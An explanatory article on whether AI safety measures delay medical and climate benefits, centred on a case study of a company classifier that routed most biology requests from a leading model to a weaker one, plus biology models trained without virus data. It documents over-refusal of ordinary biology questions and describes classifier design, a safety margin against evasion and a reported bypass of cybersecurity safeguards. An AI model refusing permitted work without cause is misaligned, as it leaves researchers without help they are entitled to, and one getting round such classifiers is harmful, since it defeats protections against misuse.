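# Whether concern about AI risk and safety regulation delay beneficial uses of AI

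## The claim that AI safety costs lives, and how it can be tested

AI safety loosely refers to the research, company policies and laws that aim to stop artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns catastrophes, such as a terrorist using an AI model to help build a biological weapon, or AI systems escaping human control. Since 2023, a number of investors, think tanks and technology executives have argued that this work is itself harmful. They expect AI to find new drugs, catch disease earlier, drive more safely than people do and help limit climate change, so they conclude that slowing AI causes preventable deaths. Their opponents answer that hospitals, drivers and voters will only accept AI they can trust, so carelessness is the most likely cause of delay.

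Both sides make a claim about cause and effect. Evidence can help test it, though much of the argument so far has relied on principle and prediction.

### The claim and its proponents

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto": "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted a milder line, that AI "can save lives — if we let it". Andreessen's firm was still promoting the essay in January 2026, when it reposted an episode of its podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

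Free-market think tanks make the same case in more measured language. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, criticizes safety regulation for weighing "speculative fears" against benefits that are already visible and growing. It gives self-driving cars and healthcare tools as examples of life-saving inventions that caution could slow. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for a six-month freeze on AI work. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, says a freeze might delay early detection of strokes, heart attacks and cancers, treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, control systems for fusion reactors, and better carbon capture.

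Thierer has continued to make this argument. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up his position as "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that narrow laws should deal with specific abuses. In September 2025 Thierer told Congress to keep European-style regulation out of America. A year later he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

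These claims differ in strength. Orrell and his co-authors say that a pause "might" delay medical advances, while Andreessen says that any slowing will kill people. Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer, argues in *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, published in The National Interest, that the damage is already happening and that rules inspired by the AI safety lobby are "actively preventing these benefits from manifesting". He blames measures including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the new government AI safety institutes, but does not name a drug, a diagnostic tool or a climate project that any of them held up.

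The history of nuclear energy is still a reason to take the worry seriously. *Radical Optionality*, an essay announced by the Institute for Law & AI, grants that calls to regulate speculative AI risks somewhat resemble past calls to regulate nuclear energy. Overregulation of nuclear energy arguably kept cheap, clean power off the grid, and the essay estimates that the resulting air pollution likely killed hundreds of thousands of people.

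### The reply: safety makes deployment possible

Venkatesh Rao sums up the reply in the motto of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026): "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument usually depends on an accident. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), a Straits Times column, John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and lead regulators to overreact. A related argument is that even without a disaster, doctors and patients won't use a tool they distrust, whatever the law allows.

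People on this side of the argument often expect as much from AI as Andreessen does. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the same essay he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He does not want a halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected calls to slow down that September and wanted AI developed "as fast as we can", as CBS News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026).

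The reply that a disaster would set AI back by years should be tested as strictly as the claim that a safety rule will lead to deaths, since both rely on predictions of what would happen otherwise. The histories of driverless cars and gene therapy, where serious accidents did occur, offer some evidence.

### Four premises

For AI safety to cost lives in the way its critics describe, four things have to be true.

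1. AI would bring large medical and climate benefits.
2. Concern about risk produces restrictions on AI.
3. Those restrictions are the binding constraint on the benefits.
4. The lost time is not made up later.

Almost everyone in the debate grants that AI will bring large benefits, but the evidence is uneven. Some benefits are already measurable. Brian Williamson, a technology-policy consultant writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, cites figures indicating that Waymo's driverless cars are 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injures someone. Other benefits, such as a cure for most diseases within ten years, are still forecasts. The forecast benefits would be confirmed by drugs that pass their trials more often or sooner because AI helped to design them, or by falls in emissions that would not have happened without AI. If AI-designed drugs fail as often and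 take as long as others, restrictions on AI would delay fewer benefits.

Whether concern about risk led to a restriction has to be checked case by case, using the text of the law, the reason a company gave, and the date. A restriction might have another motive, such as cost, competition or fear of lawsuits. The concern might also have produced a rule too weak to restrict anyone. Biden's order is a possible example. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), a Cato paper critical of such rules, describes the order's computing-power thresholds as reporting limits, which trigger government oversight once a company trains a large enough model. President Trump repealed the order within days of taking office in 2025. If it had been holding back medical AI, someone should be able to identify a project that moved forward after the repeal.

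The claim also requires that the restriction apply to the AI that brings the benefit. In answer to Andreessen, Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. That was a fair question about much of the 2023 debate, but the implied answer, that nobody was, became harder to defend once companies began to limit what their models will do for biologists. Whether a restriction affects a useful tool depends largely on whether the tool is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) or a small specialised system, such as one that reads heart scans.

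The argument depends most on its third premise. A binding constraint is the step that sets the pace of a process, so only relaxing it brings the result sooner. Suppose a company has forty promising molecules but enough money and patients to test only two a year. A rule that cuts its supply of new molecules by a quarter will hardly change when its next drug reaches pharmacies, because it already has more molecules than it can test. If the company instead has no molecules and will start trials the day it finds one, each month's delay in finding it delays the drug by a month, however many years the trials take. Defenders of a restriction therefore have to show that drug candidates are waiting for trials, not just that trials are slow.

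The best evidence that a restriction slows work would be a project that sped up when the restriction ended, or a similar group elsewhere that finished sooner without it. If nothing changes when a restriction ends, it was not slowing the work. Proponents of the claim have supplied some evidence against the premise that restrictions delay benefits. Three R Street Institute contributors wrote that many of the breakthroughs they hoped for "will already take years" to pass through development, deployment and adoption. They meant this as a reason to rely on existing law, but it is also a reason to doubt that six months without new models would noticeably delay those breakthroughs.

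Whether lost time can be made up depends on the substitutes. A scientist whose questions one model refuses may soon get answers from another, and a hospital that waits a year may get a better tool. A temporary delay can still cause deaths, but it does far less harm than a permanent one. The Cato Institute warns that regulation could strangle AI, but also that advanced AI is "sure to proceed apace" whatever Western governments enact, with free models that anyone can download. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the second is true, American companies may lose business to Chinese ones while patients wait hardly any longer.

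Together, the four premises amount to a counterfactual delay, which is the difference between when a benefit arrives and when it would have arrived without the measure. If a company closes a model to a virologist for six months and she switches to a rival's after two weeks, the counterfactual delay is about two weeks. The delay can also be negative. A safeguard brings the benefit forward if it prevents an accident that would have led to a five-year ban, which is what Rao and Thornhill are betting on.

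A safety measure that causes a long delay could still prevent more deaths than the delay causes. Fortune also asked Andreessen about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, but the four premises cover only deaths caused by delay.

### Three routes to delay

Concern about risk can slow useful AI by way of laws, by way of companies' own safeguards, or through a general climate of fear.

Laws are the easiest to trace, but counting them is not very informative. Levine reports that American states considered more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted fewer than 100. He sorts the enacted laws into those that call for studies of AI, those that create liability for AI-generated content such as deepfake pornography, and those that regulate AI models themselves. He thinks only the last group seriously threatens AI development.

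Companies also limit their own models where no law requires it. They may block certain questions, keep hazardous data out of training or hold a model back from release. The delay depends on what the company limits. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as running frontier research below its top speed "while continuing to deploy AI". Under pacing, a hospital keeps every tool it has but gets the next generation of models later. By contrast, a biologist whose questions a model refuses loses the use of a tool that already exists.

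Huang has complained that doom-laden messages are "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful, as TechSpot reported. In Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026), he said "Warning is good, scaring is less good". By May 2026, according to Ma (2026) in Fortune, he was arguing that predictions of an AI apocalypse would backfire, with worker shortages in critical jobs among the risks. Huang has a financial interest in AI investment because his company sells the chips that AI runs on, but he could still be right. Fear could deter investors, students or users even without any regulation. This is hard to test using total AI spending, which can rise during a scare and still be lower than it would otherwise have been, or go to chatbots when it might have gone to hospitals.

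### Two kinds of rule under one word

In this debate, "safety" refers to two kinds of measures, and confusing them leads to much misplaced blame. Catastrophe-focused measures are laws, company policies or proposals meant to prevent mass death or loss of control over AI. Ordinary product rules guard against everyday harms such as misdiagnosis, crashes or privacy breaches, whether or not AI is involved.

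Williamson's article for CEPA conflates the two. He warns that by "doubling-down on AI 'safety'" governments will delay AI that makes people safer, and that death and injury will follow. But the rules he has in mind are the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices. These are ordinary product rules. The European Commission proposed them in April 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared, and they would remain even if every law and policy against AI catastrophe were repealed. (The Act also has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, some of which do aim to prevent catastrophe.) Williamson may well be right that the high-risk duties are a bad idea, but his article is not evidence against efforts to prevent AI-enabled bioweapons or loss of control.

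His most striking figures are that an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by 17%, and a twelve-week delay by 26%. These measure the harm of late surgery, and to attribute that harm to AI regulation, one would have to show that a rule kept a particular tool out of hospitals and that the tool would have led to earlier operations. He also points out that new drugs need clinical trials however they were discovered, so much of the wait for a new drug would remain under any AI policy.

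Rules aimed at catastrophe and ordinary rules may still have a common cause. The Cato Institute essay suggests that talk of existential risk has left policymakers "all too ready to apply heavy-handed regulation" in general. If that is true, fear of catastrophe is responsible for some of the harm done by ordinary rules. Showing this would require a record of legislators who voted for a medical or consumer rule because they feared an AI catastrophe.

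### Why a chilling effect is hard to see

Some of the delay may come from chilling effects, which occur when a rule, or uncertainty about one, leads people to abandon or postpone useful activity that the rule does not forbid. For example, a small company might drop a diagnostic tool because its lawyers cannot tell whether a new law covers it.

Levine explains why such losses escape notice. In the short run, regulation adds administrative costs and reduces output, which people can measure. In the long run, the loss is projects and products that "never materialize", and a project that nobody started leaves no records. When someone does report one, it is hard to know whether it would have failed anyway for lack of money or because the idea was weak. The people best placed to report a chilling effect also often want the rule repealed. Levine's example from Colorado has this weakness. The governor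 and dozens of local companies said that the state's AI law would deter business, but this is a prediction by interested parties and not yet evidence of the law's effects.

Chilling effects may still be real. Researchers usually test for them by comparing similar companies or countries, some under a rule and some not, and counting patents, product launches or new trials before and after the rule took effect. This works tolerably well for privacy and liability law, which have been around long enough to produce data. Most measures against AI catastrophe are only a few years old, so there is much less to count.

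A fair test of the claim therefore needs cases that differ in motive, who imposed the limit, and how well its effect has been measured. Anthropic closed a leading model to biologists, and developers of biological AI chose to train without virus data. Both are voluntary limits meant to prevent catastrophe. California, New York and the EU have written laws with a similar aim. Governments and courts created medical device rules, privacy law and product liability to address everyday harms, and the effects of these limits have been measured the longest. Drug development and climate projects show what determines the speed of progress when AI is only one step among many, and driverless cars and gene therapy show how accidents affect a field. A long pause in frontier AI has only been proposed, so estimates of the deaths it would cause rely on forecasts.

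## Claude Fable 5: a leading model closed to biologists

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Programmers and financial analysts could use almost all of that capability, but biologists who asked about their research usually got answers from an older, weaker model. No law required this restriction; Anthropic imposed it because it feared that someone would use Fable 5 to help build a biological weapon. This attempt to prevent a catastrophe also limited the kind of science that AI's supporters most want to speed up.

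It is harder to say how much the restrictions delayed science, because Anthropic revised them several times over the next six months, some scientists waited much longer than others, and most of them had other AI tools in the meantime.

### Six months of changing access

Anthropic released the same model under two names. Fable 5 was open to everyone but had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, mostly through Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. Biologists had no similar program on launch day, but Anthropic promised to open one to some biomedical researchers and companies "in the coming weeks".

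When a request looked risky, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it in Fable 5's place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this applied to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic later wrote that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a much broader restriction than "certain requests" suggests.

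On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report that researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as the news site DIGIT also reported, and users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. The 19-day shutdown had little direct effect on biologists, since the model was already closed to most of their work, but it may have delayed the access program that Anthropic had just promised them.

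Anthropic first significantly loosened the restrictions on August 7. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, an access program for life scientists that it had set up with the US government. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of Anthropic's next models, gave details of the program. At that point only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic expected to open enrollment to scientists more widely "soon".

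Two months later, enrollment was open. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published when the company released its current models on November 9, called the program "recently expanded" and invited organizations doing biomedical research to apply.

Fable remains closed to most professional biology. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as subjects on which a large share of requests will go to a weaker model, currently Opus 5. Anthropic does not recommend any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. Scientists who want the full capability have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

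### How the block works

Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each request to Fable and the answer it starts to produce. To build the biology classifier, Anthropic writes rules for which topics to block and which to allow, then trains the classifier on examples it prepares from those rules. When the classifier triggers, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

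The classifier checks everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results, so a scientific paper can set it off even if the user's question would not. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the old request may then trigger the classifier again. Developers who build software on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves, or a blocked request stops. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has produced any answer. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

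Biology questions range from harmless ones, such as how vaccines work, to dangerous ones, such as how to make a weapon, with a wide ambiguous range in between. Anthropic sets its classifier to start blocking well before the ambiguous range begins, so it knowingly blocks some questions that are almost certainly harmless. It calls this band of questions a safety margin.

The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. It also makes evasion harder, because a user who gets just past the cutoff reaches only material that was probably harmless. At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules with outside advice, retrained the classifier to tell similar cases apart, and moved the cutoff closer to the ambiguous questions.

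### Why harmless and dangerous biology look alike

Anthropic gives two examples of medical work that would look alarming out of context. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every request about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have blocked requests for help with either.

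A test Anthropic ran before the launch shows that the overlap extends to newer work. Adeno-associated viruses are simple viruses that gene therapies use to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked several AI models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Its Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. That skill could help a company design a better gene therapy, but Anthropic worried that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not show that the models could design a working pathogen. It does help explain why Anthropic stopped trusting its older, much narrower block on bioweapons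 questions.

Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem. If a vaccine developer and a would-be attacker ask the same question in the same words, a classifier cannot tell them apart from the text. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that current systems cannot reliably judge whether a biological output is dangerous, and that companies should instead ask whether they trust the person requesting it, much as anti-money-laundering systems rely on banks to check their customers. Some developers of specialized biology models took a different approach and left virus data out of training.

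### What the 85% figure counts

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback on any subject. This is weak evidence about biologists' sessions, because if most sessions are about software or office work, the overall figure could be that high even if nearly every biology session triggered a fallback.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated test by an unnamed user, is more informative. It seems to predate the August update, since it compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which handled blocked biology requests before the update. The user gave both models 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test for AI models, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered every question, but Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 (36%).

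| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked how long muscles take to restore an energy store after intense exercise. The tester emphasized that high-school biology did worse than virology, but with only 15 questions in each, a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two subjects alike. The test does show that the launch classifier blocked most ordinary biology. It also shows that a student lost very little, because the older model could answer all the same questions. (People running automated jobs may have lost more. In the tester's setup, a blocked question produced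 an error message and no answer at all.)

Anthropic aimed the August update at mistakes like these. An 85% cut leaves about 15 fallbacks for every 100 before the update. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology stayed off limits. In September, Anthropic described the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

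The narrower description matters because Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier blocks something outside the topics it is supposed to block. Those topics include virology, toxicology and molecular design, so when Fable refuses to answer a vaccine developer's legitimate question about a virus, Anthropic counts the refusal as correct. It would be a false positive in the ordinary sense, which is a harmless request that a classifier blocks. Anthropic can therefore report, as it does, that biology is among the areas where its false-positive rates are lowest, while still advising professional biologists not to use the model.

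### What biologists lost

Anthropic's own results are the strongest evidence that the loss was serious. Its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. Working without human help, the model produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred its molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 then designed proteins for 12 targets. When two outside organizations tested the designs, nearly half bound to their target, compared with a typical rate that Anthropic puts at 10–15%.

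These figures come from the company that sells the product, though the outside lab tests give the last one more weight. They are also awkward for Anthropic, because its own scientists could already use a capability that it was withholding from almost everyone else in the field. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents work done partly with Mythos models and acknowledges that Anthropic's most capable model blocked life science research tasks.

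The loss to outside scientists, however, was the difference between Mythos and whatever they could use instead. In early July, HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) described a new Anthropic workbench for researchers that ran on existing models such as Opus 4.8 and required no special access. By August, Opus 5 had become the fallback for biology. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The safeguards probably lowered Fable 5's score, because they passed some of its biology tasks to Opus. Still, a scientist who had to use Opus 5 that month was not obviously worse off than someone using Fable 5 as sold.

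Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6% on the same benchmark, which reopened the gap. The gap has since narrowed in at least one kind of work. On a test of designing new binding proteins, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5, a model from the less restricted class, scored 82.6%, higher than Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and ordinary users get it with them on, so the safeguards on the weaker models may now matter more to protein designers than exclusion from the strongest one.

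pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash when users learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. It attributed the backlash to AI researchers, who may not have been doing that research themselves. Their frustration is not evidence that the rerouting stopped or slowed any project.

### Would waiting have been worse?

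Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much more precise would have delayed access for everyone by "weeks or months."

The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it would have kept Fable 5 from all users for about eight weeks. Biologists would have gained nothing from the wait, since they would have used Opus 4.8 either way. The defense therefore succeeds against a critic who thinks Anthropic should have released Fable 5 only when it was ready for everyone.

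Anthropic has a much weaker answer to the complaint that it should have admitted vetted biologists on the first day. Cyberdefenders had Mythos 5 from June 9, because Anthropic had been running a program for them since April. Anthropic promised biologists access in "the coming weeks", but even the first of them waited up to 11 weeks to be enrolled. Some of the delay has plausible excuses. The export order took up almost three of those weeks, and shortly before the launch Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards, which may have left fewer people for biology. Careless vetting could also have been worse than slow vetting. But none of this means that Anthropic had to shut out every biologist in order to release the model to the public. It seems more likely that biologists waited longer because Anthropic built the cybersecurity program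 first.

The defense is even weaker for the months since August. Anthropic compared launching with an imprecise classifier to launching late, and the more precise classifier is now in place. Anthropic still blocks professional biology because it considers the work dual-use, and that decision needs its own justification.

### What the block might prevent

Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. It cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. But in September Anthropic concluded that even the stronger Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next risk tier in its own safety policy. The block is a precaution against a danger that the company considers serious but does not place in its highest category,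 and outsiders have to rely heavily on its judgment.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 shows how hard that judgment can be. It described suspicious research by working scientists whose intent the company could not determine. They may have been legitimate researchers facing the suspicion that others in their field now face, or dangerous users with real credentials and laboratories. Because their intent is unknown, the case should not be counted as a prevented attack. It does complicate the proposal in *Know Your Scientist* to vet people instead of their questions, because a working scientist would pass a basic identity check. Vetting would also have to cover the project and the institution's oversight, and continue after users gain access.

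Substitutes also weaken the case for the block. If another company offers the same capability without vetting, attackers and biologists can both switch to it, so Anthropic's block provides little protection and causes little delay. The block's benefits and harms are greatest when Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals or when they impose similar limits.

The block may also have kept the model available. The reply to the accelerationists in Section 1 was that a disaster would bring much harsher restrictions. The export order is a small piece of evidence for this, since the government forced Fable 5 offline within three days of launch over a cybersecurity concern. A biological attack planned with Fable's help might have closed it for far longer, and to more people than biologists. How likely such an attack was without the block is unknown, so the benefit is real in principle, but we can't estimate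 how many weeks of access it saved.

### OpenAI's version, and who is left out

OpenAI introduced vetted access for biology before Anthropic did. On April 16, 2026, almost two months before Fable 5's launch, it released GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model for biology and drug discovery (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). At first only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI said it was working with organizations including the drugmakers Amgen and Moderna. Eligible organizations in other countries had to wait almost five months, until September 11, for access.

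Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure setting. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes less restricted access for vetted institutions, acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Participants get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons.

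Scientists without access to GPT-Rosalind may have missed less than they would expect from its name. On one set of 11 research tasks, it beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on only six. OpenAI also gave everyone a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. For a large American drug company, GPT-Rosalind was probably the most important substitute for Fable 5, and it was available before Fable 5 existed.

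A small laboratory, such as a two-person startup, may lack a compliance officer and the kind of secure computing environment OpenAI asks for. OpenAI's special access program is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. These institutions request an application through their account representative, and an independent researcher doesn't have one.

Anthropic says its own trusted access is open to vetted individuals as well as organizations, but in its November announcement it invited organizations to apply. Researchers abroad were also worse off, at least at first, because only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners.

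Price is a smaller obstacle. In late August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, through the heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories. But biologists and chemists got only Opus-class models, so a virologist in Nairobi could get Claude for free but not the model that an approved company in Boston was using.

The people shut out may well not be the ones who pose the greatest risk. A well-funded state program can set up a respectable front organization more easily than a small university can hire a security team. Vetting still makes misuse harder and leaves a record of who had access, but it burdens small groups most, and they have the fewest other ways to do the work.

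### How long was the delay?

The time each group waited for access sets an upper limit on the delay that the block could have caused.

| Group | Wait from June 9 | What they could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Students, patients and clinicians with everyday questions | About 2 months for most questions, including the 19-day shutdown | Opus 4.8 |
| First scientists in Anthropic's program | Up to 11 weeks | Opus models; GPT-Rosalind for some |
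| Organizations admitted later | From about 3 months to 5 months or more | Opus models; GPT-Rosalind for some |
| Professional biologists still outside the program | Almost 6 months by early December | Opus models; GPT-Rosalind if eligible |

Waiting for access usually delays research by less than the length of the wait. A design task might take ten weeks by existing methods and one week with Mythos 5, in line with Anthropic's tenfold figure. A group that waited 11 weeks for access would finish the task by existing methods in that time and lose nine weeks. If Opus or GPT-Rosalind cut the task to five weeks, the group would lose four. If the finished molecule then had to wait months for money or a place in a trial, the lost weeks would not delay the drug reaching patients. Anthropic says that many parts of drug development depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on better science.

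A research program that repeats such tasks all year can lose more, up to the full length of its wait. The delay caused by the block so far therefore ranges from zero, for a company that already had GPT-Rosalind or had more molecules than it could test, to almost six months, for a small laboratory whose whole program depended on a capability it could not get elsewhere. For a typical professional group affected by the block, a delay of a few weeks seems most likely, though this is a judgment based on the substitutes, not a measurement. The upper end of the range will keep rising as long as the excluded groups have no good alternative.

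The most useful data for narrowing the range would be the number of professional biologists whose requests Fable blocked, what they did next, and how many scientists applied to each company's program, along with rejection rates, waiting times and applicants' countries. Anthropic could also repeat the 120-question test on its current classifier and add real research questions from vetted scientists.

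The verification program offers an even better test, because it admits scientists in stages. Anthropic could check whether the laboratories that got Mythos early finish their projects faster than similar laboratories still on the waiting list.

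## Biological design tools trained without virus data

Anthropic tried to restrict access to dangerous biology information by screening Fable users' requests with a classifier. Some developers of specialized biology models had already chosen a blunter method called data exclusion, which leaves hazardous data out of a model's training set so that it does not learn the related abilities. A model trained without virus data is equally bad at virology for every user, including vetted virologists whom a company could exempt from a classifier.

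Anyone can download and test several of these models, so their lost ability is easier to measure than Fable's. It is harder to work out how much research time was lost as a result.

### What the tools do

A biological design tool is an AI model, trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules or genomes. Many of these tools work much like chatbots. A genome model learns to predict the next chemical letter in a strand of DNA, as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next word in a text. Evolution tends to weed out sequences that don't work, so a sequence that the model rates as likely has a better chance of working. A researcher can judge a mutation by comparing the model's ratings of a gene with and without it. A much lower rating with the mutation suggests that it does damage. The researcher can also use the model to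 generate new DNA sequences, though a laboratory still has to build and test them.

*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Halstead, around 2024) reports that such tools already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy. A vaccine developer might use one to find a more stable version of a viral protein, and an antibody company might use one to narrow thousands of candidates to a few dozen. Gene-therapy companies use them to redesign their viral shells to reach the right cells. Other researchers want to design bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria and might cure infections that antibiotics can't.

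The tools are dual-use. A forecast of how an influenza virus will evade people's immunity would help a vaccine maker prepare for it, but could also help someone trying to make a more dangerous virus. Halstead worries mainly that design tools could make attacks deadlier than any natural pathogen would allow, whereas chatbots mostly help people with less skill. He thought that most tools posed little risk and that novices could not yet use them, but he expected general-purpose AI to change the latter. Mythos 5 designs proteins without human help, which suggests that this change has already begun.

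### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, developed Evo 2 with Stanford, Nvidia and others. They trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, phages and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), but left out every virus that infects eukaryotes. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they planned to give the model away and did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that harm people.

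They then checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of dangerous viruses on a US government list. Its ratings of mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. It was competitive with the best protein models on human and bacterial proteins. When the team gave it part of a viral protein to complete, the output was effectively random.

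The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3-open, the freely available version of its protein model ESM3, on 2.78 billion natural proteins. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, it removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that leaving out viral proteins "noticeably reduced" the model's performance on virus benchmarks, but they give no figure.

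Data exclusion may not explain all of this weakness, because protein models perform poorly on viruses even when developers don't exclude them. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compared predictions for 41 sets of viral mutations and 33 sets from cellular organisms. ESM-2, an older model whose developers did not exclude viruses, did worse on the viral sets, especially for long proteins. Viruses evolve fast and make up a small part of most training data, so an Evo 2 trained on everything might still have been mediocre at virology, though probably better than random.

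The best way to separate these causes is to train otherwise identical models with and without viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses this design to compare protein models whose training data excludes human-infecting viruses, eukaryote-infecting viruses, all viruses, or all viruses plus the non-viral proteins that closely resemble them. Developers can use comparisons like these to learn whether a narrow exclusion would give them the safety they want while hindering research less.

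### Which research needed the missing data

Much of medicine loses nothing when biological design tools are trained without virus data. Evo 2, for example, can help interpret mutations in human genes, including BRCA1, where some variants greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. In one test, Brixi and colleagues had it sort almost 35,000 single-letter changes outside the protein-coding parts of human DNA into harmful and harmless. The largest version scored 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Research on enzymes, bacterial genomes or antibodies against cancer doesn't depend on knowledge of human viruses either.

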